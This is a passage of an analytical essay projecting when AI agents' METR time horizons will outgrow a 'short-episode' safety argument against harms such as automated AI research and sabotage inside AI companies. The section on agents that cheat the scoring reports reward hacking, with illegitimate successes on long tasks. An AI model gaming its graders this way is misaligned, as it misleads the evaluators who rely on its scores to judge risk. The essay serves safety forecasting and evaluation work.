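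Cost probably explains much of this. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they would have to leave their jobs. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, and puts the cost at over a million dollars. Those hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, so the higher figure assumes specialists who charge over $300 an hour. Both figures cover only successful attempts, and some people would fail.

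Very long tasks are also harder to define. METR wants tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, and Cotra points out that such tasks become rare as length increases. Several people can share a month of software development fairly easily, and they would usually finish it sooner than one person would. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a month but a large team only a week would then count as a one-week task.

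If the longer tasks in a suite are easier to divide than the shorter ones, an agent's measured horizon may rise without a matching improvement at work that can't be divided. The measured horizon would then be too high for a harm whose critical task length is the length of its longest indivisible piece, and the safety argument would hold for longer than projected.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. In March, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of over a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a compiler, although the best measured horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours.

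Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (about 40 hours), and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article gives no uncertainty interval or success rate for the work-week figure, though METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon.

The 40-hour figure fits the earlier measurements. It is 2.3 times the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, or 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that growth would take just under five months, from April to early September. This is a weak check because both numbers are very uncertain, but it gives no sign that the new suite is on a very different scale. The 40-hour figure also makes the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 look unlikely. If that model's horizon had been 66 hours in February, the best models of the autumn should have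 been well past a work week.

A reasonable starting estimate for the 50% time horizon in autumn 2026 is 40 human hours. The range for automating AI research and for self-sustaining agents is 20 to 160 hours, so this estimate is twice the low end and two doublings below the high end.

### Errors in the human times

The new suite relies heavily on estimated human times, so the accuracy of those estimates matters. METR checked it using tasks from the older suite that had both an advance estimate and a measured time. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. On this evidence, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily have a true length of 15 or 100 hours.

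Errors of this size matter less when they are independent, because many of them cancel. With METR's figure for the noise, the average of 20 independent estimates would typically be off by about a quarter. But if the same few researchers made all the estimates and tend to guess high, adding more tasks doesn't remove that bias.

Even independent errors in the human times make the horizons of the best agents too high. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because somebody happened to be slow or to guess high, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than their listed times. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats this estimate as very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction between zero and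 60%.

Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If one person finishes a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, METR records six hours, although a typical person evidently needs longer. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on November 29, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

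For Claude Opus 4.6, the two corrections nearly cancel. METR's noise adjustment multiplies the horizon by 0.64, and counting failures multiplies it by 1.28 to 1.47. Together they multiply the original 12 hours by 0.82 to 0.94, which gives about 10 to 11 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because the corrections may well interact.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, because independent errors mostly cancel and the intervals were already wide. But shifting every human time in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

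The logistic formula shows why horizons can be so much less certain than their growth. An agent's odds of success depend only on the ratio of its horizon *h* to the human time *t*. If every human time should really be *c* times longer, the same record of successes and failures fits equally well with a horizon that is also *c* times longer:

$$\left(\frac{ch}{ct}\right)^{\beta} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

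Every agent's horizon then changes by the same factor. An agent with twice its predecessor's horizon still has twice the horizon, so the doubling time doesn't change.

The expiry date depends only on the logarithm of the current time horizon, so an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon, or about 1.2 doublings, moves the date by about 4.8 months in either direction at four months per doubling. With a starting point of 40 hours, that factor allows anything from 17 to 92 hours. The disagreement over whether a harm would take a person 20 hours or 200 moved the date by 13 months. Somebody with limited time to improve the estimate would usually do better to study the harm than to refine the horizon.

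An error in METR's human completion times may cancel out, because the number of doublings left depends on the critical task length divided by the current horizon, and both are measured in human time. If METR's contractors were slow, and the evaluator estimates the harmful task's length for people who are equally slow, both figures are too high by the same factor and the estimated date doesn't change. The date does change if the evaluator has a top specialist in mind, so the critical task length should be the time a skilled newcomer would need, as in METR's measurements.

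Errors leave the doubling time unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted harder tasks were also more skilled, and asked METR for the data. If they were, the listed times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the newest agents' horizons are too low relative to those of older agents.

Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the longest tasks actually take twice as long as listed, the horizon has risen to 32 hours, doubling every 3.2 months, and a projection from the measured values would give too late a date. METR has a related worry. Most of its longer tasks have no timed attempts, so their lengths are estimated, and a consistent error in those estimates could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The extended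 suite doesn't remove that worry, because its task times are mostly estimated.

### Agents that cheat the scoring

An agent can sometimes satisfy the program that scores its attempts without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. According to Metavert, METR found in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

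Suppose an agent appears to succeed on half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, but 16% of those successes aren't real. Its true success rate is 42%, or odds of about 0.72 to 1. With a slope of 1, its horizon is about 8.7 hours instead of 12, a difference of roughly half a doubling, or two months.

In June 2026, METR calculated a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half at four months per doubling, so the uncertainty is large even on a logarithmic scale.

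The figure of 11 hours is best treated as a floor, because it counts cheating as failure, and an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving those runs out probably overestimates the time horizon, because agents presumably cheat more on tasks they find difficult, so the remaining runs are easier than the full set. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how easy the scoring program is to fool. A developer can't safely use the floor to support the short-episode argument, which needs evidence that the agent is unable to do long tasks, because a run with cheating doesn't provide that evidence.

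### Models missing from the measurements

Published time horizons lag behind the models in use. A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and involves about a thousand runs, followed by checks for cheating. The delay is often longer. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR added it to its page on February 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February and was added on April 15.

METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement, and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. The page also gained no new model between May 8 and early October 2026. At one doubling every four months, a reader who took the latest published value as current in October would have underestimated the current time horizon by a factor of about 2.4. Dating each value by the model's release and projecting forward corrects for this,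 as long as the trend continues.

It does not correct for models that developers use internally before release or never release. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered both kinds of model from mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to Metavert's summary, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. For the companies' internal models, METR thought a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours were likely.

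The 50% comparison is not very informative, because the older suite stops being reliable at 16 hours. At 80%, the internal models were ahead by a factor of 2 to 2.7, or 1 to 1.4 doublings, which corresponds to a lead of about four to six months. The lead probably varies a lot with each company's release schedule. Mythos Preview came out in April with horizons very close to METR's internal estimates, so some of the March gap may have closed within weeks.

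Automating AI research and sabotaging an AI company's work would both happen largely inside AI companies, where staff may already be using unreleased models. If those models are still about as far ahead of released ones as they were in March, the short-episode argument stops holding there four to six months earlier than public measurements suggest. A developer can test its own strongest model instead of estimating, but outsiders mostly can't. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

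## Choosing a doubling time and projecting forward

Turning the gap between 40 hours and a critical task length into a date takes an estimate of how long each doubling lasts. Let $h_0$ be the current time horizon and $D$ the doubling time in months. After $m$ months, the best agents' horizon is

$$h(m) = h_0 \times 2^{m/D}$$

The short-episode argument expires when the horizon reaches the critical task length $L$. Setting $h(m)$ equal to $L$ and solving for $m$ gives the wait:

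$$m = D \log_2\left(\frac{L}{h_0}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Two working months, or 320 hours, is three doublings above 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it takes 10.8 months.

An error in the doubling time changes every wait by the same percentage. If doublings take 25% longer than estimated, a wait of 8 months becomes 10 and a wait of 20 months becomes 25. An error in the starting horizon instead shifts every expiry date by the same number of months. If agents' true horizon is already 80 hours, each date comes 3.6 months sooner, whether the critical task length is a month or a year.

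Which error matters more therefore depends on how long the harmful task takes. The starting horizon could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the projected date by 4.3 months at this pace. Using a doubling time of 4.9 months instead of 3.6 adds 1.3 months per doubling, which exceeds 4.3 months after about 3.3 doublings, at a critical task length of roughly 400 hours. It is more useful to check the starting horizon first for shorter tasks and the doubling time first for longer ones.

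The two errors can also reinforce each other. If both numbers come from one fitted line and METR's measurement of the newest model is too high, the line ends too high and is too steep. Both errors make the estimated expiry date too early.

### Seven months, four months or 3.6 months

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published the first estimate of the doubling time, about seven months. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, from 2019 to early 2025. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) split the data by year and found that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

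Later estimates mostly put the doubling time for recent models near four months. Poleg, who charts the results file behind METR's measurements, gives METR's own fits for two periods. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzes the data with a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. The newest figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

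| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 only | 6.1 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 4.4 months |
| METR's fit, from Poleg | 2019 to April 2026 | 6.2 months |
| METR's fit, from Poleg | 2023 to April 2026 | 4.2 months |
| Moss, February 2026 | Models measured on the enlarged suite | 4.3 months (3.7–5.1) |
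| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models, with the newest results | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) |

Poleg gives two fits, which come from the same file and differ only in where they start. For a critical task length of a working year, which is 5.6 doublings away, the choice of fit moves the expiry date by more than 11 months.

If the pace has been constant, a longer window gives a better estimate of the doubling time, because the noise in each model's measurement matters less. Suppose a leading model comes out every two months, the true doubling time is 3.6 months, and each measured horizon has a 95% interval from half to twice its value. A line fitted to one year of models would then typically give a doubling time between 2.7 and 5.5 months, while a line fitted to three years would typically give one between 3.3 and 3.9 months.

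Short windows are also more sensitive to mistakes that affect only the newest models. When METR corrected its software mistake in March 2026, some recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the trend line joins the first model in the window to the last, and only the last model's horizon falls by 20%, a four-month doubling time becomes 4.5 months over a one-year window but only about 4.1 months over three years.

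But the pace has evidently not been constant. Moss found that including models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in mid-2024, puts a kink in the trend, and thought a line with a break around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would look better than a single straight line. If growth did speed up around then, data from before 2024 mainly reflects how AI companies used to make progress, and including it makes the estimated doubling time too long. Cotra relied on the longer trend for a forecast in January 2026 and within two months judged that forecast much too low.

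Still, starting the window where growth speeds up uses the data twice, once to choose the window and once to fit the line, so a lucky run of strong models will look like a new trend. This is one reason to use the whole interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months and not only its middle.

The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a month, from 165 days to 131. That drop is larger than the difference between the four-month and 3.6-month estimates, so the newest figure may only reflect the longer tasks and isn't good evidence that growth has sped up again. Uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans matters less, since the changes of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found would move the date for a working year by at most two months.

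The best single doubling time to use at present is 3.6 months, because that estimate is based on the most recent models and the longest tasks. Seven months is a useful slow case, since growth ran at about that pace for years and could return to it.

### Dates for a working month and a working year

The following dates start from a horizon of 40 hours at the beginning of November 2026. Someone who prefers to start a month earlier or later can move every date by a month. A working year is 2,000 hours and a working month is a twelfth of that, or 167 hours. (Using 160 hours instead brings the date forward by about a week.)

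A working month of 167 hours is about 4.2 times the current 40-hour horizon, or 2.06 doublings. A working year is 50 times the current horizon, or 5.64 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in 7.4 months and a working year in 20.3 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | March 2027 | October 2027 |
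| 3.6 months | 10-fold | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months | 5.5-fold | September 2027 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | January 2028 | February 2030 |

These dates are for released models at a 50% success rate on well-specified software tasks. Models that companies use internally could reach the same task lengths several months earlier.

Even in the slowest row, agents reach a working month by January 2028. If a developer thinks a harm would take a person a month, disputing the doubling time doesn't help much, because all the estimates of when the safety argument stops holding fall within about 15 months of each other. The doubling time matters more for a working year, where the dates are spread over 28 months and a developer could reasonably plan for either end.

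### Whether every doubling is equally hard

The formula treats the step from 40 hours to 80 as the same size as the step from 4 minutes to 8. Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt this. They found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so an agent could gain the 3.9 doublings in that range with only a little improvement.

To test their flexible curve against a straight line, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted both on four, and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible curve did better on all twelve accuracy measures, though for most individual models the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era.

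So part of the growth since 2023 was easy. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a window that starts with GPT-4 includes most of the flat stretch. If that stretch explained the fast pace, growth should have slowed once models passed it.

The recent pace doesn't seem to depend on the easy part of the suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, was already above the flat stretch in early 2025. Going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, and agents did it in about 20 months, or 3.8 months per doubling. This calculation uses only two points, and the 40-hour figure is rough.

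Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force horizons to grow at a steady rate. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and found that after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability in general than of the exact length of task that agents can do. Steady growth in ability makes it reasonable to project an expiry date, but the date itself depends on how ability converts to task length, and nobody knows whether that conversion stays the same for longer tasks.

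They warn that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with length for tasks longer than those they studied. If 160-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 40-hour tasks, an agent that could do one could soon do the other, and the argument would fail about seven months earlier than the formula predicts. If instead each doubling is twice as hard as the earlier ones, the same two doublings would take more than 14 months. There is some reason to expect the slower rise in difficulty, since very long projects are often easier to divide, but an early mistake in a long project also has more time to cause damage.

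### The case for faster growth

If AI systems help build better AI systems, each doubling could take less time than the last. The strongest evidence for this comes from METR, which assessed in October 2026 how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)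 adds that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check METR's judgment about the cause.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of overall progress. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and AI researchers mostly speed up the improvement of algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds.

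Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally.

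These numbers are relevant to the critical task length for automating AI research because they are close to both METR's tenfold speed-up of researchers and Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Cotra is right, the short-episode argument no longer works for this harm at Anthropic, regardless of the dates in the table.

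That would also be some evidence about the critical task length. If Anthropic's internal models are four to six months ahead of public ones, their horizon in early November was roughly 90 to 130 hours. A company may therefore be able to double its rate of progress with agents whose horizon is somewhat shorter than a working month.

Halving the doubling time to 1.8 months to reflect the twofold speed-up would count much of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month estimate already includes models built during the faster period. The public record also shows no matching jump in horizons. They rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours a little over 11 months later, which is three doublings at 3.7 months each.

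Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar point about the index that METR used. Public models alone are consistent with a constant pace, apart from one step up at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so it may show up in public horizons later, as those models or their successors come out. If the earlier doubling time was about 4.3 months and the growth rate of horizons really did double, the new doubling time would be about 2.1 months, the low end of METR's interval. But a point on a benchmark index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of doublings, so this calculation shows only that the fastest row of the table is possible.

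Whether the acceleration continues matters more than its present size. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Their simpler extrapolations, which add no further speed-up from automation, put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model includes that further speed-up and gives a median of February 2027 across the runs that match METR's current estimate. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors.

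In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts the shorter timelines but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. For it to do so, more capable AI has to provide more research labor, that labor has to produce more effective research, and the research has to improve capabilities enough to start the next round. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. The other two steps could still weaken as computing power becomes scarce or good ideas become harder to find.

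A simple calculation shows how much continued acceleration would change the dates. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$m = 3.6 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

Reaching a horizon of one working month takes 7.0 months instead of 7.4, which makes the date less than two weeks earlier. Reaching one working year takes 16.1 months instead of 20.3, which moves the date from July 2028 to March 2028. In this model, any number of doublings takes at most 36 months in total, so horizons would become infinite before November 2029. One can use the model for the next few doublings without accepting that prediction.

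### The case for slower growth

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic doubled its pace without running out of computing power for experiments, and that METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from going faster still. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that extra research labor is nearly useless without more chips. It doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. If labor grows tenfold while computing power for experiments hardly grows, researchers will eventually have far more ideas than they can test. Some algorithms also work, or show their value, only in very large training runs, so even faster researchers can't discover them until there are enough chips for those runs.

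Spending on chips has limits too, but they are probably too far off to affect most of the dates in the table. Suppose a company's largest training run costs $10 billion, computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, and chips give 40% more computing power per dollar each year. The cost then grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches a trillion dollars after about five years. Even the slowest estimate has agents completing tasks that take a person a working year in a little over three years.

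Limits on reinforcement learning could slow growth sooner. This kind of training, in which software rewards a model for completing tasks, suits the programming tasks in METR's suite. Developers could increase it very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. If it uses 10% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share rises to 25% after one year and about 63% after two. In the third year there isn't enough computing power to continue at that rate, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power.

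If the fast pace since 2024 came mostly from this one-time increase, the doubling time could lengthen again toward seven months. The timing of the kink fits this explanation, because reasoning models such as o1 rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal without any very large jump in horizons. If this scaling explained the faster pace, the rise should have been less even. The latest estimate of 3.6 months also shows no slowdown, although its upper limit of 4.9 months is compatible with a mild one.

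If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then returns to seven, agents still reach a working month in June 2027, before the slowdown, but they reach a working year in January 2029 instead of July 2028. A gradual slowdown has a similar effect. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, agents reach a working month after 7.8 months and a working year after 25.6.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that horizons on METR's suite keep growing while useful ability in ordinary work grows more slowly. If this is right, the trend on the suite would be the same, but we would have to draw different conclusions from it.

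### What the data can and cannot tell apart

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, in which horizons gain the same number of minutes each month, or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

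The data give little basis for choosing among the growth curves that remain plausible. Moss fitted four curves to results from AI models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. One was a plain exponential, two allowed growth to speed up in slightly different ways, and the fourth levelled off at a maximum ability. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

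| Shape of growth | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

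Moss's month appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, since with a 4.3-month doubling time agents would reach a working month about a year sooner. That explains most of the difference from the June 2027 date above. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss points out, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

The dates projected by the exponential and quadratic curves are 10 months apart for a one-month time horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

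A METR researcher replied that the accelerating curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the older models and got much the same result, and the kink was still a problem for every smooth curve. Adding old data therefore doesn't settle the question, because a single curve has to explain both the slow and fast years.

Waiting for new data helps less than one might hope. Starting again from 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, we can compare a constant doubling time with one that gets 10% shorter or 10% longer after each doubling.

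| Time from November 2026 | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 320 hours | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 2 years | 1,600 hours | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |

After one year, all three horizons lie within a factor of two of each other, which is about the uncertainty of a single good measurement. Measuring several models would reduce that uncertainty, but only if METR can still measure horizons of hundreds of hours. After two years, the accelerating case would be obvious. By then, agents' horizons would have passed a working month in all three cases and a working year in two of them.

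## Adjusting for the success rate that matters

All of these dates are for tasks that agents complete half the time. METR leads with the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate reliably, not because agents become dangerous at that success rate. If a harm requires near-certain success, the short-episode argument holds for longer than the 50% dates suggest, but it fails earlier if an agent can keep trying until it succeeds once.

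### Two conversion rules

The simplest way to convert one success rate into another comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The 50% horizon *h* acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and the horizon at any other success rate *p* is

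$$t_p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under METR's logistic curve, the conversion depends on how steeply success falls with task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is then about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a ratio of exactly one fifth, the exponent 1/*β* in METR's formula is ln 5 ÷ ln 4, or 1.16, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon (1 ÷ 99^1.16).

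The table applies both rules to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours (1/3.1) | 8 hours (1/5) |
| 90% | 6.1 hours (1/6.6) | 3.1 hours (1/13) |
| 99% | 35 minutes (1/69) | 12 minutes (1/207) |

### Comparing the rules with measured horizons

METR has measured enough 80% horizons to check these ratios. The values for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo, the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Ord, and the rest from the table of current horizons above.

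| Model | Released | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 5.6 |

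Ord's rule predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and all nine models have higher ratios. When Ord wrote, the main evidence was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio of 3.9 was within the margin of error. The median is now 5.5. At that ratio, Ord's rule makes the 80% horizon 1.8 times too long, so an evaluator using it would put the 80% date about three months too early if horizons double every 3.6 months. A ratio of five is closer, though still slightly low.

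Ord has since withdrawn the model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve suits METR's data better. This curve has an extra number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower *k* means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, and every one was significantly below 1. The horizon at success rate *p* becomes

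$$t_p = h\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1/6.6 of the 50% horizon, which is reasonably close to the measured ratios. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about two minutes.

The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but according to Ord they disagree about 99% horizons by a factor of 20, which is 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. If one task in 50 is impossible because of a mistake in its setup, no agent can score above 98%. Even with perfect tasks, an evaluator would need about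 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 99%.

### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

Mixing tasks that are easier per minute with harder ones can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord's 2025 paper already explained in a footnote. A curve with *k* below 1 therefore does not by itself show that agents settle in, or that one which has survived the first hours of a given task will probably finish it. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of the tasks and never fails on the rest. Across all tasks, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts still going, 17% fail in the second hour and 10% in the third. The overall rate falls because attempts at the hard tasks fail and drop out, while the risk on each task stays the same.

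Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this explanation always works for a logistic curve if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is true of every model in the table except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio is slightly above a quarter. The curve alone therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information because tasks differ in difficulty, which makes an agent's runs on one task resemble each other. When Zhao used these runs, nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data appeared to fail at a rising rate as tasks went on. But none of the ten did when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts. The result also depends on the assumption that the first part of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same length. Zhao tested this assumption by giving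 Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

Experiments that count an agent's steps instead of human time also give mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the failure rate per step rises over long runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% that a constant failure rate predicts. The suggested reason is that agents persist in an early mistake. However, the average over all ten models in that study fell only from 76% to 51%, which is well above the roughly 34% that a constant failure rate predicts.

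An evaluator can still convert between success rates, because the conversion needs only the overall curve, not its cause. The measured ratio is best for 80%, and a wide range is best for 99%. The cause becomes important when an agent can make repeated attempts, because differences between tasks can make an agent fail repeatedly at the same one.

### A dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks drawn at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

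Moss first thought that METR was measuring tasks of average difficulty. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random draw, because it fits the curve to tasks of every difficulty, and Moss conceded that the description was wrong. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

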